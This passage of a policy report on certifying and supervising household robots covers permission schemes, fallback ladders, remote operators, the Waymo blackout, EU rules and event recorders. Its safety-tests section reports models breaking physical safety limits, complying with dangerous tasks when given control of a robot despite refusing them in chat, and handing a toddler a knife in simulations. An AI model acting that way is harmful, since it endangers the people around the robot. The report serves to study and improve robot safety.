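| 0.5 | 2 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 9% |

A robot that needs help three times as often as the limit allows would pass one time in five, and a robot exactly at the limit would fail about one time in four. Eide and Holt call their numbers informed proposals, to be revised as evidence comes in, and they want monitoring to continue after a robot qualifies. Monitoring would eventually expose many of the robots that passed by luck, as long as somebody is there to intervene. When the flat is empty, a flood would go uncounted because nobody is there to stop it.

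The people running the trial must also decide beforehand how to score it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and setting the conditions for a claimed level in advance. It describes a system whose success rate fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when evaluators applied the benchmark's own step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes came after it. A household trial would involve similar choices, such as whether picking up a dropped can counts as an intervention.

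### What the threshold would mean at home

The 400 hours apply to an institution, and Eide and Holt give no figure for a private household. At 400 hours, a robot that waters plants for 15 minutes each weekday would need more than six years to complete its trial. Reaching 1,200 hours would take more than 18 years, by which time the owner would have replaced the robot.

Grouping chores into a broader class would speed this up. A robot that did four hours of general housework a day would reach 400 hours in 100 days and 1,200 hours in 300. But someone would have to supervise it throughout, and people buy these robots largely to save time on housework.

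A maker could instead combine records from many customers. About 960 households with the same watering schedule would produce 1,200 hours in a week. That would be good evidence about the average home, but it could obscure a problem at a particular sink, where watering cans tend to slip and block the drain. LEA avoids this by counting only hours worked at the site itself, but that makes permissions for short chores almost impossible to earn. A sensible compromise would use the combined records to show that the robot can handle a can, then require a few supervised fillings at the owner's sink, including one where somebody deliberately knocks the can over.

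LEA is just as strict about moving a robot between its three environment classes: controlled industrial sites (E0), certified institutions (E1) and private households (E2). Evidence from one class does not count towards a higher one, so even a spotless record in a care home would not help a robot qualify for use in a flat.

Eide and Holt's support for this rule is weak. They cite a 2022 study by Saplacan and Tørresen of how older people perceive social robots, which did not compare how often robots fail in institutions and homes. A better argument for some such rule is that a robot's record in a care home partly reflects the work of the staff on duty, who can correct a mistake before it becomes serious. A flat has no staff, and the robot may encounter sinks, pets and clutter that it never encountered on its meal rounds.

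But the rule goes too far in treating all evidence alike. A household permission could accept existing evidence that the robot's hand can hold a full can of water, since that depends little on who owns the building. It could still require new evidence that the robot would call a remote operator from an empty kitchen, because its record of calling a nurse is almost no guide to that.

### Losing a permission

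If a robot stops meeting the conditions, LEA suspends its permission and lowers the robot by one autonomy level without waiting for a person to decide. A near miss or minor injury also leads to automatic suspension. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, leads to revocation and a mandatory report.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a similar asymmetry for software agents, applied to each skill separately. An agent needs both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation to move up, but the system moves it down automatically when its work gets worse. This makes sense for robots too, because an unjustified promotion can cause damage as serious as a collapsed ceiling, whereas an unjustified demotion only leaves someone with a chore such as watering the plants.

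LEA, however, grades incidents by injury. A procedural failure that injures nobody, such as the flood, falls into the lowest class, which leads only to a log entry and a mark against fallback integrity. If that mark took the robot's fallback integrity below 98%, as a single failure in fewer than 50 exceptions would, the robot would lose its level. Otherwise it could use the same tap again on Thursday morning. A version for homes would have to count serious damage to property as grounds for suspension.

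### Safety tests of the model

Eide and Holt first want evidence that the robot's AI model respects physical safety limits. They rely on ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests that Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. One part tests how well models judge the severity of a possible injury, another tests whether they obey limits on force and reach for a particular robot body, and a third uses videos in which a danger develops. By Eide and Holt's account, every major model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the limits at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together.

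The 30% violation rate comes from 2025 models, and newer ones have improved a great deal. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells customer-service software, reproduces DeepMind's figures from July 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work and tracks its progress, followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time, compared with 47.2% for DeepMind's April model. The general-purpose models Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.9% and 91.4%. These scores may not measure quite the same thing as the violation rate, but by still using the older result, Eide and Holt make the models of late 2026 look worse than they are.

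With a score of 97.9%, the model still missed about one instruction in 48. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) similarly calculates that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes daily.

DeepMind introduced a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its July models. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, it covers four abilities of an AI agent in charge of a robot:

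- refusing tasks that break its operating constraints
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- holding back tasks that the robot probably cannot do
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced the test but gave no scores, which according to Utomo are in a separate safety report. An owner therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the model meets the standard that Eide and Holt propose for a provisional permission in a care home, a violation rate below 15% on tasks near people. Eide and Holt also want results for the exact version in the robot, and DeepMind has since moved on to Gemini Robotics 2.5, which InfoQ covered in November in *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026).

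The robot needed the fourth ability at 10:08, when a person was available to help. A good score on the second would be less reassuring, because that ability covers hardware faults and people standing too close, but not a running tap.

Results from chat do not carry over well to robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave models the same dangerous tasks in writing and while they controlled a robot. Across models, refusals fell from 73% or 84% in text, depending on the wording, to between 18% and 25% when the models had control. On a physical robot, six models refused in 18% of 612 trials. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in everyday situations and found that Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Such failures often happened because models misunderstood their surroundings. The researchers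 designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates do not predict how often a robot would do this in a real home.

A robot that refused every dangerous request could still have flooded the flat, because "Water the plants" is not a dangerous request. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) discusses such cases, in which a harmless instruction becomes risky because something in the home changes. It argues that a robot should remove the hazard and finish the task safely, since halting leaves the task undone. If a tap were running, halting would also leave the hazard in place.

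### Between Sunday and Wednesday

By 10:08 on Wednesday, the owner's instruction no longer fit the conditions in the kitchen. The watering schedule rested on the unstated premise that water from the tap would drain away, which was true until the can slipped. The *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* includes requests that rest on a false premise, where a robot should ask or decline.

The robot had changed too. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* describes models that can improve through frequent updates, but an update that improves average performance can still make one chore riskier. If the old software retried a failed step and the new software moved on, the robot might finish most chores faster but do worse at the sink. LM1 would require the maker to test each release for such regressions, but Eide and Holt do not say whether an update restarts the 400-hour count.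 If every update restarted it, a robot with monthly updates would never qualify, but without any restarts, a robot could rely on a record built up under different software. The maker could restart the count for only those tasks where the robot's behaviour had changed, if it could reliably identify them.

The owner's consent may also weaken as it passes from one system to another. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) gives the example of a resident who tells a home hub to "keep the house tidy". The hub asks a kitchen robot to clean, and the kitchen robot arranges for a delivery robot to dispose of expired items. Each step is a plausible reading of the one before, but the resident never agreed to have anything thrown away.

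A chain can exist inside a single robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that hands movement over to a second model. If the second model receives only "open the tap", it has no information that the owner wanted the plants watered and the floor kept dry.

Haklidir proposes a score for deciding when a robot should ask again:

Γ = α·*I* + β·*t* + γ·*D* + λ·*A*

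Here *I* is how irreversible the action is, *t* is the time since consent as a share of the longest time consent can stay valid, *D* is the number of handovers as a share of the maximum allowed, and *A* is how ambiguous the instruction was. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. In a hospital example, Haklidir gives irreversibility a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. A robot about to give oral medication, three hours and three handovers after the patient agreed to "daily care", scores 0.495. This is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient again. A robot moving a pillow scores 0.215 and can go ahead.

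Invented inputs show how the same weights apply to the tap. Suppose consent lasts a week and three days have passed, the instruction has gone through two of at most five handovers, and its ambiguity is low, at 0.1. Opening a tap is easy to undo, so its irreversibility, *I*, might also be 0.1. The score is then about 0.23, and the robot proceeds. If the drain is blocked, running water could cause irreversible damage. Setting *I* to 0.8 raises the score to about 0.51, and the robot should ask. Haklidir would require fresh consent for any action with an irreversibility of 0.7 or more, whatever its total score.

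The calculation helps only if the robot repeats it while the water runs and treats leaving a tap open as an action. Asking the owner would have achieved nothing that morning, because the owner did not look at the phone until 12:30. The score also has no term for software updates, so Tuesday's update would not have changed it. Haklidir presents the score as a way to structure a risk assessment and says the weights and threshold still need testing in each setting.

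### Certificates and credentials

Feng and colleagues, who defined the five user roles for AI agents, propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and surroundings. A certificate for the plant-watering robot might let it carry cans on its own but require a person's approval to use a tap. If the certificate covered only a specific software version, Tuesday's update would have invalidated it until somebody reviewed the change.

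Wybe Labs has a draft certificate for complete robots, the Cognitive Robotics Accreditation Benchmarks (CRAB), which an independent body would award. It has eight separate scores, including self-correction and how well the robot copes with unfamiliar situations. In Eide and Holt's care home example, the robot's weighted average is 857, but it scores only 720 for unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750, so it gets a conditional result and stays under closer supervision. An owner deciding about the tap would need that kind of detail, because a robot with a high average could still cope badly with a blocked drain. CRAB has sets of tests for healthcare, administration and industry, but none for private homes.

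Eide and Holt would register signed assessments on a blockchain, so that anyone could detect later changes. They acknowledge that this would prove only that a certificate existed at a certain time and that nobody had altered it. It would not prove that the assessors were competent or that the certificate was still valid.

A *delegation credential* records whose authority the robot is acting on, while a certificate describes the robot itself. The owner's app might sign a statement that names the robot, the chore, the room and an expiry date. A system that passed the chore on would attach its own signed statement with the same or narrower limits, and the next system would check the whole chain of statements before acting. Haklidir notes that existing designs extend OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to another, and were intended only for digital agents.

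Haklidir proposes that a robot's consent record list the person who agreed, the permitted actions, places and times, and anything the person ruled out. It would also state whether the robot may pass the task on, with "no" as the default. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also restricts delegation. An agent at its second-highest level can act alone within set bounds, but only an agent at the highest level can hand part of its authority to another. Manifund's *Open tool for consumer AI safety*, a funding proposal, describes similar controls for household robots. Software would allow each action, block it or hold it for consent, and the owner could revoke the robot's authority.

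Credentials of this kind could stop a robot from treating "keep the house tidy" as permission to throw away food. They would have done little about the tap, because the owner really had authorised the robot to water the plants and every signature would have been valid. The permission lacked a condition on how to use the tap. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) shows one way to write such conditions, as numerical rules. One rule limits a robot to 30% of its top speed when a person is less than a metre away. The owner's permission could similarly require the robot to close the tap within five seconds if it is open and the can is not under it.

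The permission could also name the software version it covers. At 10:00 on Wednesday, the robot would then have found a mismatch and not touched the tap, and the plants would have gone unwatered until the owner approved the new version. Owners who get an approval request after every update may soon approve them all without reading them, so the maker would have to limit requests to changes that affect water, heat or something else that can do serious damage.

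## When something unforeseen happens: fallback and remote supervision

A permission can include a rule to close the tap if the can slips, but only if whoever wrote it thought of that. Robots will also meet situations that no rule covers. The usual plan is that the robot detects a problem, puts itself in a safe state, sends a message and waits for a person to decide what to do. Every part of this plan has to work when the home is empty, because nobody is there who might hear the water if the robot misses it.

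### The fallback ladder

LEA, the permission scheme from Wybe Labs, requires a version of this plan. After any exception, the robot must work through what Eide and Holt call a fallback ladder, with steps numbered F1 to F5. Recovering by chance instead counts against the robot's fallback integrity.

| Step | What the robot must do | What that would have meant at 10:08 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Secure any object it is holding | Little, because the can had already slipped |
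| F2 | Announce its status | A warning in an empty kitchen |
| F3 | Withdraw to a safe position | Moving away from the sink |
| F4 | Notify the responsible person | A message that the owner reads at 12:30 |
| F5 | Wait for a person to intervene | Standing still while the water runs |

The robot in the tap case sent the message but carried on with its chores instead of waiting. Water would still have reached the flat below if the robot had followed every step of the ladder, because none of the steps is to stop a process the robot has started. A robot could therefore get a perfect score for fallback integrity and still flood the building.

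The ladder suits Eide and Holt's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home, because the main hazards there are the robot's movements and the tray it is carrying, and staff are nearby. A household version needs an earlier step, in which the robot closes or turns off whatever it has opened or turned on. A separate device, such as a leak sensor that shuts off the water supply, would help if the robot could not reach the tap or had misjudged the sink.

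The ladder also starts only once the robot recognises an exception. At 10:08 its software detected a failed step but treated it as a scheduling matter. It could have kept a list of everything it had opened or switched on, and treated any failure as an exception while anything remained on the list. This would not have required it to understand drains.

### Trying to recover first

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a sequence of fallbacks for when a robot's software finds none of its possible next actions acceptable. The robot first brakes, using a manoeuvre that its designers have verified for every state within its operating limits. It then backs up a short way to the last point where it had an acceptable action. If that fails, it searches again with more candidate actions and a shorter planning horizon. As a last resort, it asks for a remote operator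 and saves what it observed for later analysis.

This order has advantages in an empty home, where help is slow and many problems are small. A robot that drops a can should usually pick it up and try again. A strict reading of LEA would require the robot to notify someone every time. An owner who gets such messages all day will stop reading them.

But backing up doesn't undo the effects of the robot's movements. Its hand can retrace its path away from the sink and still leave the tap open.

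The two schemes also measure different things. LEA scores how faithfully a robot follows the steps, while *Calibrated Predictive Safety* recommends that developers report how often robots reach each step and how often they collide with something. It recommends reporting both because a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful. An owner would want the figures from both schemes, as well as a measure of the damage done while the robot was following its steps, which neither scheme provides.

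### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is safe if nothing gets worse while the robot stands still.

| Where the robot stops | What may happen | Safer state | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a sofa | Nothing | No change needed | Unlimited |
| Beside an open fridge | Food spoils | Door shut | Hours |
| Beside a running tap | The sink overflows | Tap closed | Minutes |
| Beside a hot hob | A pan boils dry and catches fire | Hob off | Minutes |
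| In a lane of traffic | An ambulance cannot get past | Parked at the kerb | Seconds to minutes |

Self-driving car engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for four years that SAE's standard should set minimum requirements for that state. Smith thinks a car that waits for remote help by stopping in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, even if its maker calls it level 4. A home robot that halts next to a running tap has the same problem, because the risk keeps growing after the robot stops.

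### Calling for help

Both ladders end with a person who can act remotely. 1X's Scheduled Expert Mode provides one for NEO, but only by appointment. This suits a chore that the owner expects to be difficult, but not an unexpected problem such as a can slipping. The owner could take over instead, but would need a virtual-reality headset, which few people take to work.

Tau's technicians oversee its cleaning robots throughout a visit, so a robot should not have to wait for someone to answer a call. But if the pilot loses contact, as happened on that first visit in San Francisco, the robot can use only a fallback that it can carry out alone.

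Robotaxi companies have more experience with remote help than anyone in household robotics. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies in the United States how they use it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, is openly critical of the industry, but its figures come from the companies' replies. Remote assistants generally respond to a car's requests for help, approve a plan or explain a confusing scene, while the car does its own steering and braking. Tesla's assistants can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants step in.

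The report pays much attention to *latency*, the delay in the connection between a car and its remote assistant. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Such delays would matter to an operator guiding a robot's hand around a wine glass, but not to one responding to a running tap, where the important delay is the time before anyone looks at the kitchen.

Even a remote operator who looks at the situation may get it wrong. The report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Remote operators of home robots could make similar mistakes because they join partway through and see only what the cameras show. For example, an operator who reads "watering failed" might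 reasonably tell the robot to skip the plants and carry on.

### Sixteen hundred stoppages

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars sat in the road waiting for an answer.

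At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited Waymo data showing 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 robotaxis had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted each stoppage as a separate vehicle.

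SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

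Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service earlier. Smith suggested that the queue of requests may also have contributed to the problem. If a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order.

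Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is roughly one for every 43 cars. This can work only if the average car needs a person less than about 2.3% of the time and the cars rarely need help all at once. During a blackout, many cars need help at the same time.

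The company's main remedy is to have its cars request help less often. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars cross dark junctions without contacting an assistant. This shortens the queue by removing a human check under unusual conditions, which is reasonable if assistants nearly always answered yes. Waymo also seems to have learned to suspend service sooner. When heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

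Robots that share a system can also fail together. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The police suspected a system failure. One passenger said they repeatedly tried to reach customer service and got no response, according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

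Home robots share software too, and the robot in the tap case had received an update the night before. Suppose a maker has 1,000 robots at work and 20 remote operators, and each request for help takes three minutes. If each robot needs help once every five hours of work, about ten operators are busy at any moment and requests rarely have to wait. Now suppose a bad update makes each robot need help once every hour of work. The 20 operators can handle about 6.7 requests a minute, so each robot gets help once every 150 minutes. It works for 60 of those minutes and spends the other 90 waiting or being helped.

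Demand rose fivefold, and the response time rose from about three minutes to an hour and a half. At six litres a minute, an open tap would release 540 litres in that time. The operators would need to handle the most urgent requests first, so the robot has to report that water is running, not just that it is stuck. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had set up a form of triage for its own operational problems.

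### Supervision under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* sets health and safety requirements for machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. Its third annex covers *autonomous mobile machinery*, meaning mobile machines that can perform all their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. The annex defines the *supervisory function* as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders.

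Section 3.2.4 of the annex requires such a function "where relevant", and sets these conditions:

- The supervisor can only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- The supervisor can do this only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are working.
- The information sent to the supervisor must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
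- It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The last condition applies to the function, not to the supervisor's attention, so it does not ban unattended work. "Non permanent" surveillance allows the supervisor to look away, and a machine whose connection and alerts are working could apparently continue while its supervisor is at lunch. The requirement to alert the supervisor is more open to argument. A maker could say that sending a message is enough, while an injured person could reply that a message to a silenced phone did not alert the supervisor.

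The same annex has stricter rules for machines that a person drives remotely, which must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Section 3.2.4 has no equivalent time limit for a supervisor. A cautious maker could add one, so that a robot suspends risky work when nobody acknowledges an alert within, say, a minute. The maker would still have to specify what the robot does next, since stopping alone would leave the tap open.

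The list of permitted orders causes a similar difficulty. A supervisor who sees water running could stop the robot, but it is unclear whether "a safe state" includes the kitchen or only the robot. The maker might satisfy the rule with a single "make safe" order that has the robot close the tap by itself. A supervisor who steered the robot's hand to the tap would go beyond what section 3.2.4 allows, and the maker would have to treat that as remote control. The supervisor also needs a view of the working area, but the robot's cameras no longer show the sink once it has gone to the bedroom.

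These rules may not apply to the robot in the tap case. Article 2 of the Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi probably falls under the radio equipment directive, so a robot vacuum cleaner sold to households is probably outside the Regulation.

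A humanoid is harder to place, because the Regulation's definitions do not include "household appliance". NEO's maker, 1X, sells it for housework, which is a good reason to call it one. But unlike a dishwasher, NEO walks, can lift 154 pounds by 1X's figures, and takes on new tasks after the sale. If the exclusion does apply, the result is odd, because a robot that a cleaning company designed for its own staff to use would probably have to meet the supervision rules, while a similar robot that a household bought and left alone in the same kitchen would not.

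### Whether supervisors notice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person must watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does, using skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. NEO's battery lasts about four hours, well beyond that limit.

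Experiments broadly support the argument. In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley had people control a simulated robot that handled nuclear materials, at several levels of automation. More automation helped while everything worked, but people who had kept more control coped better when the automation failed. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues similarly found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at dealing with failures. These losses were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

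Most of these experiments used students, so they are a weak basis for predicting how much slower a trained operator would be at one level of automation than another. Much broader evidence supports the more general point that people are poor at watching for rare events, and that point applies to owners too.

A newer field test gives some idea of how many robots one person can handle. In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) put one operator in charge of five different robots on outdoor terrain that simulated the Moon's surface. The robots divided the exploration and measurement tasks among themselves according to their abilities, and the operator could step in or take direct control. One robot failed completely during the mission, but the team finished 82.3% of its tasks. The autonomy ratio was 86%, and the operator's workload was 78.2%.

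Oberacker and colleagues present that workload as low, but it leaves little spare capacity. If each robot needed a person for the remaining 14% of the time, five robots would take up 70% of one person's time and seven would take up 98%. With seven, a robot would have to wait almost any time two problems occurred at once. The test involved one operator on a mission with a known start and end, so it provides little evidence about workload six hours into a night shift.

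The number of robots per operator is therefore a compromise. An operator with very few is idle for long periods and may stop paying attention, while one with too many cannot respond in time. Makers can partly avoid this compromise by building robots that reliably detect problems and call the operator, who then doesn't have to keep watch and can do other work between calls. The maker then has to make each call easy to understand.

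Operators who answer a call from a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen start with no knowledge of the situation. They need to learn within seconds what the robot was doing, what it has left open or switched on, and what it has already tried. An operator can act on "Kitchen tap open, drain blocked, water rising", but not on "Task 1 incomplete", which the owner could safely ignore on most mornings.

### The unread alert

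The owner in the tap case received an alert at 10:09 and read it at 12:30. The table shows how much water would have run after 10:08 if somebody or something had closed the tap earlier. The response times are invented, and the flow is six litres a minute as before.

| Response | Tap closes | Water after 10:08 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot closes the tap within five seconds | 10:08 | 0.5 litres |
| The robot calls an operator at once, who takes three minutes | 10:11 | 18 litres |
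| The robot alerts the owner at 10:09, waits a minute, then calls the operator | 10:13 | 30 litres |
| The robot calls at once, but the operators have a 90-minute backlog | 11:38 | 540 litres |
| Only the owner can respond, and does so on reading the alert | 12:30 | 852 litres |

The robot's own action is by far the best protection and the only one that does not depend on a connection. The next best is an alert that goes to somebody else if the first person does not answer. The robot's software treated the alert as delivered once sent, when it should have waited for the owner to acknowledge it. LEA has the same weakness, since F4 requires the robot to notify the responsible person and F5 has it wait, with no time limit or second person to contact.

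Passing on the alert has a drawback that is not in the table. To close the tap, a remote operator has to look through cameras inside someone's home when the owner has not replied and cannot agree to it. Some owners would rather risk a wet floor, while others would want the operator to connect at once for running water but not for a fallen plant. The owner could make that choice on Sunday, along with the schedule, and name a neighbour with a key who can be called if the operators are busy. The family downstairs, who have not been asked, would probably prefer that the owner let the operator connect.

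## What the robot records

Nobody was in the kitchen when the can slipped, so anyone who wants to know why the tap stayed open has to work it out from the robot's *event log*, a time-stamped record of what it sensed, decided and did. Engineers already keep logs to find faults, but they know the software well enough to fill in gaps. The neighbour downstairs or an insurer's investigator has never seen the robot before and needs a much fuller record.

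### What a stranger needs

| Item in the log | What it could show about Wednesday |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Whether the camera had the sink in view when the can slipped |
| Commands and the movements that followed | That the robot opened the tap and never tried to close it |
| Software version | That the robot was running Tuesday's update |
| Active instruction | That the robot was following a schedule the owner set on Sunday |
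| Alerts | The wording of the message, and when the owner opened it |
| Human interventions | That no remote operator connected |
| A trusted clock | Whether 10:08 on the robot was also 10:08 on the owner's phone |

Commands and movements need separate entries, because a robot's hand can miss a tap it was commanded to turn. *LogLook* (2026), a planning system for robots with grippers, records both without relying on the AI model that chose the action. After each command, its software adds a line recording how far the fingers are open and how high the hand is, or noting that the robot did not carry out the command. Such a line would have shown the hand reaching the tap, but not whether the water was draining, because LogLook leaves the model to judge whether an action achieved its purpose.

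*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for software agents, also records the safety rules applied to each proposed action, the result of each check and the version of the rules in force. If a person approved the action, the recorder stores who approved it, when, and the prompt they saw. The prompt's wording matters because an owner who pressed "Yes" under "Water plants, weekdays, 10:00" agreed to less than one who read "The robot will run the kitchen tap while you are out".

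Missing entries are hard to interpret. If the log does not mention a remote operator, perhaps nobody called one or the robot does not log calls. The maker can reduce this doubt by publishing a list of what the robot records and by having the robot write a routine entry every few seconds, so that gaps are easy to notice.

The robot's clock matters because the evidence comes from several machines. The robot records when the can slipped, the maker's server records when the alert went out, and the owner's phone records when the owner opened it. If the robot's clock ran two minutes fast, the alert would seem to have gone out before the can slipped. The robot should compare its clock with an outside time source and log every correction.

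### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They argued that without one, investigators could not establish how and why a robot caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots.

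Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft standard five years later in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think it irresponsible to deploy a social robot (a service robot designed to interact with people) without one. The draft describes a software module that holds three types of record.

| Record | Required fields | Optional fields |
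|---|---|---|
| Metadata (one record) | Robot's name and manufacturer; name and contact details of the person responsible; name and version of the recorder | Robot's version and serial number; operator |
| "Data data" (one record) | Number of records stored; position of the next free slot; date and time of the oldest and newest robot data | A field the maker defines |
| Robot data (many records) | Time on the robot's own clock | Commanded and actual position of each motor; battery level; touch, infrared, line-following and temperature sensors; gyroscope and accelerometer; sound clips; camera stills; text commands and replies; decision code and reason; Wi-Fi status; a field the maker defines |

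Every record also includes its size, the date and time it was written, and a checksum. The checksum is a short code calculated from the record's contents that helps reveal accidental damage.

The paired motor fields let a reader tell a bad decision from a bad movement. The decision field holds a four-digit code and a reason, if the robot can supply one. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot logs code 0020 and "obstacle detected" as it turns left. Each maker or operator chooses its own codes, so an outsider needs the code list to interpret the log.

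Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues also want the stored data to help a robot answer its user's question, "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge in a footnote that a robot reading from its own recorder would break the one-way rule. A maker could avoid this by giving the robot a separate copy of the data.

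The draft has some gaps in the tap case. Almost everything in a robot data record is optional, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time. The draft has no dedicated field for an alert or a remote operator's session, although the maker could use its own field for both. The robot's version number is also optional and is stored in the single metadata record. After Tuesday's update, the recorder would either rewrite that record and lose the previous version number, or keep it and leave the wrong version in the log.

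The suggested sampling rates are also slow for a robot with hands. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. It takes well under a second for a can to slip. One image might show the can upright under the tap and the next might show it lying across the drain, but the images wouldn't show whether the robot knocked it over or let go.

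When its memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data. At the default rates, it writes 36 records a minute, or 5,148 between 10:07 and 12:30. If the robot had carried on with its chores and its recorder had room for 5,000 records, it would have overwritten the records of the tap opening and the slip before the owner read the alert. The recorder should lock the relevant records as soon as a step fails.

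The draft's sample log illustrates the clock problem. A "Run" command appears after an entry from 08:40:38 but is timestamped 08:40:27, the same time as an earlier "Halt" command. This is almost certainly a copying error, but in a real dispute an investigator would have to consider whether the clock had jumped or somebody had inserted the line later.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which Winfield co-wrote, left open what such a recorder should store, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy. The 2022 draft gives provisional answers on contents and timing. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the project has also taken its work to a parliamentary group in the UK.

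### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958. According to Winfield and colleagues, early recorders stored the time, navigation data and control movements, while modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements, including the headings, speeds and altitudes selected on the autopilot. These autopilot settings correspond to a robot's active instruction because they show what the machine was set to do.

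Cars have event data recorders, which typically save a few seconds of data around a crash, when they detect a sudden change in speed. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for these recorders in 2004 and revised it in 2021. An overflowing sink causes no such change in speed, so a home robot needs either continuous recording, as in an aircraft, or triggers that suit a home, such as a failed step while a tap or hob is on.

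IEEE also has a transparency standard for autonomous systems, IEEE 7001. It defines measurable levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so a robot can score well for its user and badly for an investigator. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that IEEE has ratified the draft standard and that designers can use it to assess an existing system or specify a new one.

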